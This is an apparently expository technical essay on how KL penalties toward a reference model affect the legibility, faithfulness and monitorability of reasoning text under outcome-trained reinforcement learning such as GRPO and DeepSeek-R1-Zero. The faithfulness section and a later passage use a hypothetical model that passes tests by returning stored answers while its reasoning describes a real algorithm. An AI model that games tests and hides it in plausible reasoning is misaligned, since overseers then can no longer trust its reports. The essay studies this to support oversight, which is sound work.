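# KL Penalties Toward a Reference Model and the Legibility of Outcome-Trained Reasoning

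## Outcome-trained reasoning and the penalty toward a reference model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called its reasoning text or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, this text can run to thousands of words. Developers build these models largely through reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model to produce more of whatever was rewarded. For problems with checkable answers, the reward is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

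An outcome reward does not grade the reasoning text, but people want to read that text because it is often the easiest place to see what a model is doing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count reading it among the most effective oversight tools for current AI systems. They also cite as a warning sign OpenAI's report of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

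KL penalties predate reasoning models and have been proposed as a safeguard for legible reasoning. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the model diverges from a reference model, a frozen copy of the pretrained or instruction-tuned model that training started from. If the reference writes readable prose, a model kept close to it should too. Several widely copied training recipes omit the penalty. Whether this makes reasoning less legible depends on what the penalty measures.

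### How outcome reward reaches the reasoning text

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to a question, each with its own reasoning text, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the failed attempts less probable.

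The algorithm has no information about which sentence led to the right answer, so it raises the probability of all of them. It reinforces a lucky guess, a redundant check or a stray word in another language as much as the step that solved the problem. Training therefore changes the reasoning text even though only the answer is graded.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) documents the effect in a model trained with almost no other influence. DeepSeek started from a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written examples, and rewarded only correct final answers and the placing of the reasoning between a pair of markers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it went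 back over its work. The text also became hard to read, and single responses sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

The reward did not target any of these changes. Some of them probably helped, since longer reasoning leaves room for checking. It is harder to tell whether the language mixing helped. When DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, performance fell slightly, which suggests either that the mixing was slightly useful to the model or that any extra requirement on the text lowers performance.

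### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Complaints about reasoning text often conflate several defects. Legibility is how easily a human or another model can read and follow the text. The scoring guide in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) strictly separates legibility from quality, so a confused argument that goes down a wrong path still counts as legible if a reader can follow it. The guide has a separate score for completeness, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. Text in a different language from the question can get zero for legibility and full marks for completeness. Language drift is the movement of reasoning text away from ordinary human language during training, and R1-Zero's mixed English and Chinese is a mild case.

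Faithfulness is whether the reasoning text reflects what the model actually does in its output. Text can be perfectly legible and fail this. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest gap between neighbouring numbers once a list is in order, and its reasoning text runs: "I will sort the list, walk through it once, and keep the largest difference. An empty list returns zero." The code that follows has no sorting and no loop. It compares the input with the three lists in the test file and returns a stored answer for each. Anyone can follow the text, and it misdescribes the code. (The code is also a case of reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the task or its grader instead of doing the task.)

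Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. A reader of only the two sentences above would miss the stored answers, so here the unfaithful text is also useless for monitoring. But faithfulness and monitorability can differ. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied reasoning models on factual questions that came with a hint from an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished the answers that the hint had changed from those it had not, while seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for one property does not establish the other. They define faithfulness more strictly, as a match between the text and the model's internal computation, which is harder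 to test than a match between text and output.

Process supervision scores the reasoning itself: a person, a program or a second model rates the steps, for instance on whether each is valid. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, compares this with outcome supervision, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. In its version of process supervision, a separate reward model scores each step, and a token's credit is the sum of the scores from its own step onward, so a bad step also lowers the credit of the text before it. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models of either kind for R1-Zero because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs.

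A KL penalty acts on every token of the reasoning text but does not assess whether a step is valid, so it is neither an outcome reward nor process supervision in this sense.

### Divergence with two tokens

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average, over text drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable that text is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

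The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. Take a point in the text where only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's text:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161\approx 0.37\text{ nats}$$

Forward KL averages over the reference's text:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx -0.294+0.805\approx 0.51\text{ nats}$$

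This small gap widens quickly as training goes on. If the trained model moves to 0.999 and 0.001, so that it almost never uses the second token, reverse KL rises only to about 0.69, which is nearly its maximum against an even reference. Forward KL rises to about 2.8 and has no upper limit. If the reference instead gives 0.999 and 0.001 and the trained model uses both tokens equally, reverse KL is about 2.8.

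Reverse KL penalizes a model heavily for writing what the reference would almost never write, but only lightly for dropping something the reference often writes. Forward KL penalizes such omissions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the standard terms for this difference. Forward KL encourages "mode covering", where the model spreads its probability over everything the reference does, and reverse KL encourages "mode seeking", where the model may settle on one of the reference's habits and drop the rest.

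The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL because training already samples text from the model, so the only extra work is computing how probable the reference model makes that text. In reasoning text, reverse KL penalizes gibberish heavily but missing explanations only lightly. If the reference explains a certain kind of step half the time and the trained model never does, each omission adds at most 0.69 nats to the penalty.

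### The GRPO objective

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced and that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. It scores each answer against the others that the model wrote for the same question. The quantity that training tries to increase is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{S_1+S_2+\dots+S_G}{G}\Big]$$

where $S_i$ is the score of answer $i$. To get it, take a clipped reward term $C_{i,t}$ for each token, subtract the KL penalty, and average over the tokens of the answer:

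$$S_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(C_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\big)$$

with

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

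The symbols are these:

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model in training, and $\pi_\theta$ for that model as a probability distribution over text (reinforcement learning calls it the policy).
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions $q$ from the training set and over the answers sampled for them.
- $G$ is the number of answers per question: 64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in R1-Zero.
- $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer, reasoning text included, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it.
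- $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the recent snapshot of the model that wrote the answers.
- $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's probability now to its probability under that snapshot. It starts at 1.
- $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_{i,t}$ is its advantage: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In outcome training it is the same for every $t$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range, and $\mathrm{clip}$ forces the ratio to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.
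- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the coefficient that sets the weight of the KL penalty against the reward. Training code estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens.

Suppose four attempts at a question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token of the others gets about −0.58. The first part of the objective raises the probability of the tokens with a positive advantage until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Past that point, because of the $\min$ and the $\mathrm{clip}$, raising the probability further does not increase the term in this round.

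The penalty is small beside these numbers. DeepSeekMath set β at 0.04, which gives a penalty of about 0.015 for the 0.37 nats in the two-token example. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.0004. These sizes are only a rough guide, because training responds to how each term changes with the weights. The penalty also applies to every token in every round, while the advantages within a group always sum to zero. If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and only the penalty contributes to the update.

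### Step size and distance travelled

The objective contains two older copies of the model. The snapshot $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is updated during training, while the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed in the strict version of the method. Clipping compares the model with the snapshot, so it limits how far the model can move in one round but not where it ends up after many rounds.

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that at the common setting of ε = 0.2, clipping lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise to 0.012 in one round. After 25 such rounds, the probability is 0.95. The model moved at most about 0.1 nats from its previous version in each round, but its reverse KL from the starting point is now about 4.2 nats at that token. A penalty toward a frozen reference applies to the full 4.2 nats, whereas clipping only limits the change within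 each round.

Some KL penalties measure divergence from the model's own previous version, so, like clipping, they don't limit cumulative drift from the reference model. Trust Region Policy Optimization, which predates large language models, measures divergence this way. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety rules, also penalises divergence from the old policy. The formula is almost identical to GRPO's, with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a reader who sees "KL penalty" in a training report has to check which policy it uses. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the effect in diffusion models, where the old model changes at each iteration and drift from the pretrained model accumulates. It addresses this with a penalty toward the fixed initial model, though a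 large coefficient slows learning.

DeepSeekMath describes an iterative form of GRPO that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each outer iteration. In R1-Zero's training run of 10,400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. R1-Zero's text became hard to read despite the KL penalty, which counts against the idea that any KL term will keep text legible. The result is weak evidence about a frozen reference, since the coefficient was very small and the reference was never more than 400 steps old.

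Resetting the reference differs somewhat from weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two on a task where the reward comes from a learned model. In theory, if each stage of training runs to its optimum, stage $i$ with resets reaches the same model as training with a fixed reference and β divided by $i$. In the experiment, shrinking β did better than keeping it constant, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the model near a region where the reward was found to be reliable in the previous stage, which is a different explanation from staying near human prose.

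### Where the penalty came from

The technique comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on data, kept a fixed copy, and then used reinforcement learning on a second network with a penalty for diverging from the copy. They worried that hand-written rewards are incomplete and that unrestrained training overwrites what the network learned from data. Histories of the field, including *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on the subject, cite this paper for dialogue agents, but its experiments were on melodies and drug-like molecules. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit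 Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on a fixed set of recorded conversations, with rewards for signs such as positive sentiment and longer chats. By their account, the penalty favoured words that were likely under the pretrained model and kept the chatbot from collapsing into a few repeated replies.

In the same year, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the method to large pretrained language models. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and then trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to score well on it. A learned reward is accurate only near the text that people judged, and a model trained to maximise it will exploit its errors elsewhere. They therefore added a penalty of β times the KL from the original model, partly to keep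 the text within the range where the reward was valid. They observed that letting the model move further from the original brought higher reward but less natural text. For some tasks they adjusted β during training to hit a chosen divergence, which was 10 nats for continuations with a positive tone. Over the 24 or so tokens of a continuation, that is roughly 0.4 nats a token, close to the shift in the two-token example.

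Protection against a faulty reward became the standard justification for the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this justification, explaining that a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward. The justification is much weaker when a program checks the answer. Lambert notes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to such exploitation and that the penalty now plays a smaller role. DAPO drops the penalty on the ground that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway.

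But Ziegler and colleagues gave another reason for the KL penalty, which does not depend on where the reward comes from. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, and they relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. A reward model trained on human comparisons of whole passages puts at least some pressure on the prose, unlike a program that checks only the final number.

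## Theory: what the penalty preserves and what limiting drift costs

An outcome reward gives the same score to every text that ends in the same answer, so the training objective can favor legible reasoning only through the KL penalty. The objective can be solved analytically, and the solution shows exactly what the penalty preserves.

### The optimum in closed form

Take a question $x$. The model writes reasoning text $z$ and then a final answer $y$, and the reward $R(x,y)$ depends only on the question and the answer. With a KL penalty over the whole text, training tries to maximise

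$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Since $R=\beta\ln e^{R/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm of the KL term, which leaves a single sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_{z,y}\pi(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

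$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained. The other term is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof with β explicit and notes that the result was already known from work on control as probabilistic inference.

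Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update for language models. The reference model is a prior over texts, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is evidence about which texts are good, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The coefficient β sets how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that using a very weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as established truth, while a strong one leads to only a modest update.

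Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model gets a certain question right 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. The optimum multiplies these odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. For β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, so the odds become 148 to 99, a 60% chance of being right.

| β | Factor on the odds | Right answers at the optimum | Reverse KL from the reference |
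|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 nats |

Accuracy changes abruptly with β because β appears in an exponent. When β is halved from 0.2 to 0.1, the model goes from being right slightly more than half the time to nearly always.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proves that as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, the optimum becomes the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, while the right ones keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, this filtering makes each right answer 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence from the reference model is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

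The 4.6 nats is the total divergence for the whole text, whatever its length. Over 1,000 tokens it averages 0.0046 nats per token, about an eightieth of the 0.37 nats in the earlier two-token example. A question that the reference model gets right once in a million attempts requires 13.8 nats. Accuracy alone therefore requires very little divergence, provided that the reference model can already produce a right answer occasionally. A trained model that diverges from its reference by hundreds of nats has moved much further than its accuracy required.

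### The reasoning behind each answer

The formula also determines what happens to the reasoning text. Summing $\pi^*$ over all reasoning texts gives the probability of an answer, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Dividing the joint probability by this one cancels both $Z$ and the reward factor, because neither depends on $z$:

$$\pi^*(z\mid x,y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y)$$

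Among texts that reach a given answer, the trained model writes each kind of reasoning exactly as often as the reference does.

The KL penalty is the sum of the divergence between the trained and reference models' distributions over answers and the average divergence between their distributions over reasoning given the answer. Changing the distribution over answers can increase reward. Because reward depends only on the answer, changing the distribution over reasoning given the answer only lowers the objective, by β per nat of divergence, so the second term is zero at the optimum.

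*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample from this conditional distribution, drawing reasoning in proportion to its probability under a language model given the question and the answer. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same conditional distribution over reasoning, even though the outcome reward does not score the reasoning.

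This is good for legibility. If 95% of the reference model's correct attempts at a question are in clear English and 5% wander between languages, the optimum's correct attempts have the same split. The overall mix of reasoning texts can still change, because texts that often lead to right answers gain share over texts that rarely do. But if the reference model is right with probability $p$, the formula implies that no text becomes more than $1/p$ times as likely as it was under the reference model.

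The protection is weakest on questions that the reference rarely gets right. Suppose the reference writes unreadable reasoning once in 100,000 attempts at a question and gets the question right 1% of the time. At the optimum, unreadable reasoning is at most 100 times as common, or once in 1,000 attempts. If the reference gets the question right only once in a million attempts, the limit is a factor of a million and guarantees nothing, because every one of the reference's rare successes could have been unreadable.

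Preserving the reference's distribution is a much weaker result for the quality of the reasoning. Suppose that, among the reference's texts with correct answers, 70% are sound and 30% contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. At the optimum, 30% of the texts with correct answers still contain such a mistake, because neither the outcome reward nor the penalty distinguishes them from the sound ones. A reader who checked the steps would mark those texts down, as process supervision does.

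Faithfulness works the same way. In the earlier example, a model passes a programming test by returning stored answers. Let $y$ be the code it writes. If half of the reference model's reasoning texts before such code disclose the trick, then half of them do at the optimum too. The penalty preserves this rate of disclosure but doesn't raise it. Because the stored answers pass the test, the outcome reward makes the trick more common, and the number of undisclosed cases rises with it. Whether real training preserves the rate is a question for experiments on reward hacking. The formula doesn't cover the stricter kind of faithfulness, a match between the text and the model's internal computation, because two models that assign the same probability to every text receive the same penalty even if their internal computations differ.

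### Ties without the penalty

With β set to zero, the objective is the expected reward, which has a maximum of 1 here. Every model that always answers correctly reaches that maximum, whether it first writes a clear derivation, a mixture of languages or a page of punctuation, or goes straight to the answer.

Korbak and colleagues argued more broadly that maximising reward alone pushes a language model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring texts. They pointed out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. They also listed earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which models trained this way lost fluency and variety. When the reward depends only on the answer, every text that ends correctly gets the highest score, so the objective does not determine which of those texts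 the model learns to produce.

Even when several models score equally well on the objective, training may still favor one of them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning inherently favors solutions close to the starting model. It first shows that discarding a model's wrong answers produces the distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the original among all distributions that are always right. This is the same filtered distribution that Kruszewski and colleagues reach by shrinking β. Shenfeld and colleagues then prove that policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning on sampled text, converges to the always-right model closest to its starting point, even without a penalty.

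If that held in general, dropping the KL penalty would not reduce legibility. But the theorem requires a finite set of outputs, a convex family of models (any weighted average of two models in the family is also in it) and further regularity conditions. Neural networks with shared weights do not in general form a convex family.

Sampling noise also causes drift. Each update uses a handful of attempts, and the phrasing that happens to occur in the successful ones gains probability. These chance gains may cancel out on average across runs, but any single run still drifts. Without a reference model, nothing in the objective would pull the run back from an accidental habit, as the KL penalty does.

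Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues give the theorem some support. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities and moved it less far from its starting point in KL. The experiments measured these abilities on standard benchmarks, so the result shows little about the readability of the reasoning text.

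### What a token costs

The optimum is where training would end, and the penalty on individual tokens shows what the KL term discourages along the way. When the trained model is certain of its next token, the reverse KL at that position is log(1/p), where p is the probability the reference model gives that token.

| Token the model is certain to write | Reference's probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
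| The right digit | 0.8 | 0.2 nats |
| A plausible wrong digit | 0.2 | 1.6 nats |
| A sound but surprising step | 0.001 | 6.9 nats |
| A stray foreign word | 0.00001 | 11.5 nats |

The KL penalty is larger for text the reference model is less likely to write, and it reflects validity only to the extent that the reference's probabilities do. It penalizes a stray foreign word about seven times as heavily as a false statement in good English. It penalizes a surprising step, which may be the one that solves the problem, more heavily than four wrong digits.

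The argument that the KL penalty supervises style but not process is strongest for errors that look ordinary, such as a dropped minus sign, a theorem applied outside its conditions, or a confident "clearly" before a false claim. Human text contains many of these errors, so a model trained on it assigns them high probability.

The best reply is that a good reference model's probabilities reflect correctness as well as style. In the table, the right digit incurs a smaller penalty than the wrong one because the reference can do arithmetic. Ten wrong digits in the reasoning incur about 16 nats, against 2.2 for the ten right ones. With β at 0.1, that difference outweighs the reward for a correct answer, so drifting into fluent but consistently false reasoning would not raise a model's penalized reward. A capable reference therefore exerts some pressure towards sound steps, and a better reference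 exerts more.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because the pressure it describes depends on the reference model's competence. Reinforcement learning is most useful on questions that the reference usually gets wrong, and on those questions the probability it assigns to a step is a poor guide to whether the step is valid. A grader that checks each step can penalize a common mistake as heavily as a rare one, but the KL penalty cannot. It therefore seems fair to say that the penalty supervises style strongly but has a weak and uneven influence on process.

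Even the penalty's influence on style depends on β. The reward never exceeds 1, so if a model's penalised objective is no worse than at the start of training, its KL divergence from the reference model can average at most $1/\beta$ nats per text. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, too low to allow one stray foreign word in every text. At DeepSeekMath's 0.04 it is 25 nats, enough for two. At R1-Zero's 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, enough for about 87, and R1-Zero also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which reset the limit each time.

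The same arithmetic applies to a habit that helps the model reach right answers. At β = 0.001, a foreign word that the model always uses incurs a penalty of 0.0115 in reward. Raising the chance of a right answer by a little over one percentage point would offset this. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.15, which no gain in accuracy could offset.

### Three theorems on language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach the subject from the other side and ask how far reasoning text can move from human language in general. They suppose that there is some true distribution $P^{(HL)}$ of what people would write, reasoning and answer together, in response to a question. They define the language drift of a model as the forward KL from that distribution, averaged over questions:

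$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute $P^{(HL)}$, but the proofs require only that it exists. Forward KL is a reasonable choice because it penalises omissions. Sullivan and Koller compare drift to forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL from the original model was a slightly better predictor of how much a model forgot than reverse KL.

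Sullivan and Koller then define training very loosely. A run of outcome training is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. A run of supervised fine-tuning is any sequence whose fit to a fixed set of example texts never gets worse. They assume that every possible text has nonzero probability under human language, the example data and every model.

Theorem 1 is that drift under outcome training has no upper limit. For each question, the proof pairs the reasoning text that people are least likely to write with the correct answer, then mixes this behaviour into the starting model in growing proportions. The reward never falls, since the added texts all end in correct answers, while the model gives less and less probability to everything people do write.

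This makes the tie described above precise. It shows that the outcome reward permits unlimited drift, but Sullivan and Koller note that it does not show that the reward causes any. They cite *RL's Razor* as a reason to expect little drift when a model can solve the task with reasoning it already has. They hypothesise that drift is a side effect of training that has to discover new behaviour, and they report small-scale runs on grade-school mathematics problems that fit this hypothesis.

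Theorem 2 establishes a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. Every human text has some probability in the example data, and the model's fit to that data may not get worse, so the model cannot abandon human text entirely. The limit can still be large, because one term in it is the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the example data. If just one human text is 1,000 times rarer in the example data than in human writing, the limit in the proof is already about 1,000 nats. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run can drift further than a run of outcome training.

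Neither theorem covers outcome training with a KL penalty, but the closed-form optimum fills the gap. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the definition of drift gives

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi^*)=\mathrm{LD}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln Z(x)-\frac{h(x)}{\beta}\Big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the share of people's answers to the question that are right. Since $\ln Z$ is at most $1/\beta$, the penalty limits the added drift to $1/\beta$ nats at the optimum. With the 1% reference and β = 0.1, $\ln Z$ is about 5.4. If people never get the question right, drift rises by 5.4 nats. If they always do, it falls by 4.6, because training has brought the model closer to what people would write.

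### Does capping drift cap reward?

Theorem 3 has the most serious implications for oversight. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on drift, some larger limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that limiting drift necessarily limits performance, and that at the frontier people may have to accept less and less readable reasoning to keep making progress.

The proof starts with the model that has the highest possible reward, which puts all its probability on the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, to which this model assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within the drift limit raises the reward. No model within the limit has a higher reward than the best one, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

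In the proof, the drift becomes infinite because of the answer alone. Forward KL over reasoning and answers together splits, as reverse KL does, into a part for the answers and a part for the reasoning given the answer. The answer part goes to infinity as the model becomes certain, even if the reasoning part is exactly zero, so the model in the proof could still write flawless human prose.

Suppose people get a question right half the time, and a model starts out writing exactly as people do. The readable models below reason before each answer exactly as people do before that answer, and only the share of right answers changes. The last model is the one from the proof of Theorem 1, stopped when it writes the strange text 999 times in 1,000. We assume that people would write that text and answer with probability $10^{-50}$.

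| Model | Right answers | Forward KL (drift) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 1.6 nats | 0.6 nats |
| Readable | 99.99% | 3.9 nats | 0.7 nats |
| Readable | 100% | infinite | 0.7 nats |
| Almost always gibberish | 99.95% | 6.9 nats | 115 nats |

The model that writes gibberish has drifted less than the readable model that never makes a mistake, according to the measure in Theorem 3. Reverse KL, which the penalty uses, ranks the gibberish model as having drifted more, as a reader would.

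The forward column also shows that the trade-off can be shallow. Each further nine of accuracy adds about 1.15 nats over the whole text, however many nines came before, and never makes the prose worse. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steep the trade-off is in practice, and that a small amount of drift may be enough for some tasks. They also say their paper contains no experiment on Theorem 3.

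They anticipate the objection about answers and respond by considering tasks that people struggle to solve. What people write about such a task is mostly wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. A model that earns more reward without changing its reasoning text must therefore write wrong reasoning followed by right answers. They argue that the words then no longer mean what they used to, which is drift in any reasonable sense.

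That would be a bad loss for monitoring, since the reasoning would read normally but mislead. But the argument assumes that the reasoning text stays fixed, and the model can instead write the right reasoning more often. If one person in a hundred solves the problem, always writing the way those people do gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, as worked out above. If one in a million solves it, the reverse KL is 13.8 nats. Reasoning that is correct where most people go wrong is unusual, but anyone can still read it.

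A version of Theorem 3 holds in the direction that the penalty measures, but only up to 4.6 nats. Below that point, a tighter limit reduces the reward, and above it, relaxing the limit doesn't increase the reward. The first table shows the trade-off between drift and accuracy below 4.6 nats. For example, reaching 60% accuracy on the 1% question takes 2.09 nats.

So Theorem 3 is mathematically correct, but it does not support the conclusion drawn from it about readable reasoning. A trade-off could still exist for reasons outside the proof. A network of limited size might reach the same accuracy more easily in a private shorthand than in full sentences, or a shorthand might fit more useful work into a limited number of tokens. Sullivan and Koller cite the slight fall in performance after DeepSeek added its language reward as supporting evidence, but that result has other possible explanations.

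### Where real training departs from the formula

All the reassuring results about the penalty assume that the model has reached the exact optimum, and R1-Zero gives reason to doubt that models do. If every stage of its training had reached the optimum, replacing the reference between stages would not have changed the distribution of reasoning given the final answer, because each new reference would have had the same conditional distribution as the one before. For any question, the share of mixed-language texts among correct answers would have stayed the same as in the base model, and texts with the same final answer would not have grown longer. DeepSeek reports that the text grew steadily longer and increasingly unreadable, which is hard to reconcile with reaching the optimum at every stage.

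The size of β explains much of the gap. The objective falls short of its maximum by β times the KL from the optimum, so at β = 0.001 a model 100 nats from the optimum falls short by only 0.1 in units of reward. Kruszewski and colleagues make the same point about the gradient. As β shrinks, the reward dominates the weight updates and the effect that would preserve the reference's variety nearly vanishes, even though the theoretical optimum preserves that variety. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the optimum. Training then produces an approximation, and because it minimises a reverse KL to the optimum, the approximation tends to keep some of the reference's ways of reasoning and drop others.

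Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *ARMOR*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until just before its accuracy on held-out problems began to fall, froze that version as the reference, and resumed training with different values of β. After 100 more steps, larger values of β had sharply reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less. The models avoided text that the reference would not write, but they had also stopped writing much of the text that it would. At the exact optimum, they would have kept all of the reference's reasoning for each answer. With β at 1.0, training was stable but the model stopped improving. This roughly matches the formula, which at that β allows the odds of a right answer to grow by a factor of only 2.7.

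Full support, the assumption that every text has some probability, holds for language models. It does not help training much, because training learns only from texts that the model samples. With 16 attempts per question and a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups contain no right answer. When a right answer does appear, it is usually the only one in its group, so the update reinforces that one text with all its peculiarities, whereas the formula weights every route to the right answer by its probability under the reference. The argument that rare correct reasoning incurs only a small penalty is limited for the same reason. Reasoning that the reference would write once in $10^{20}$ attempts adds 46 nats of KL, which the penalty would allow, but no training run would ever sample it.

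The formula also assumes a KL over the whole sequence. GRPO instead computes the divergence token by token and adds it directly to the training loss. As *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains, this gives biased gradients, so GRPO does not optimise the objective the formula is derived from.

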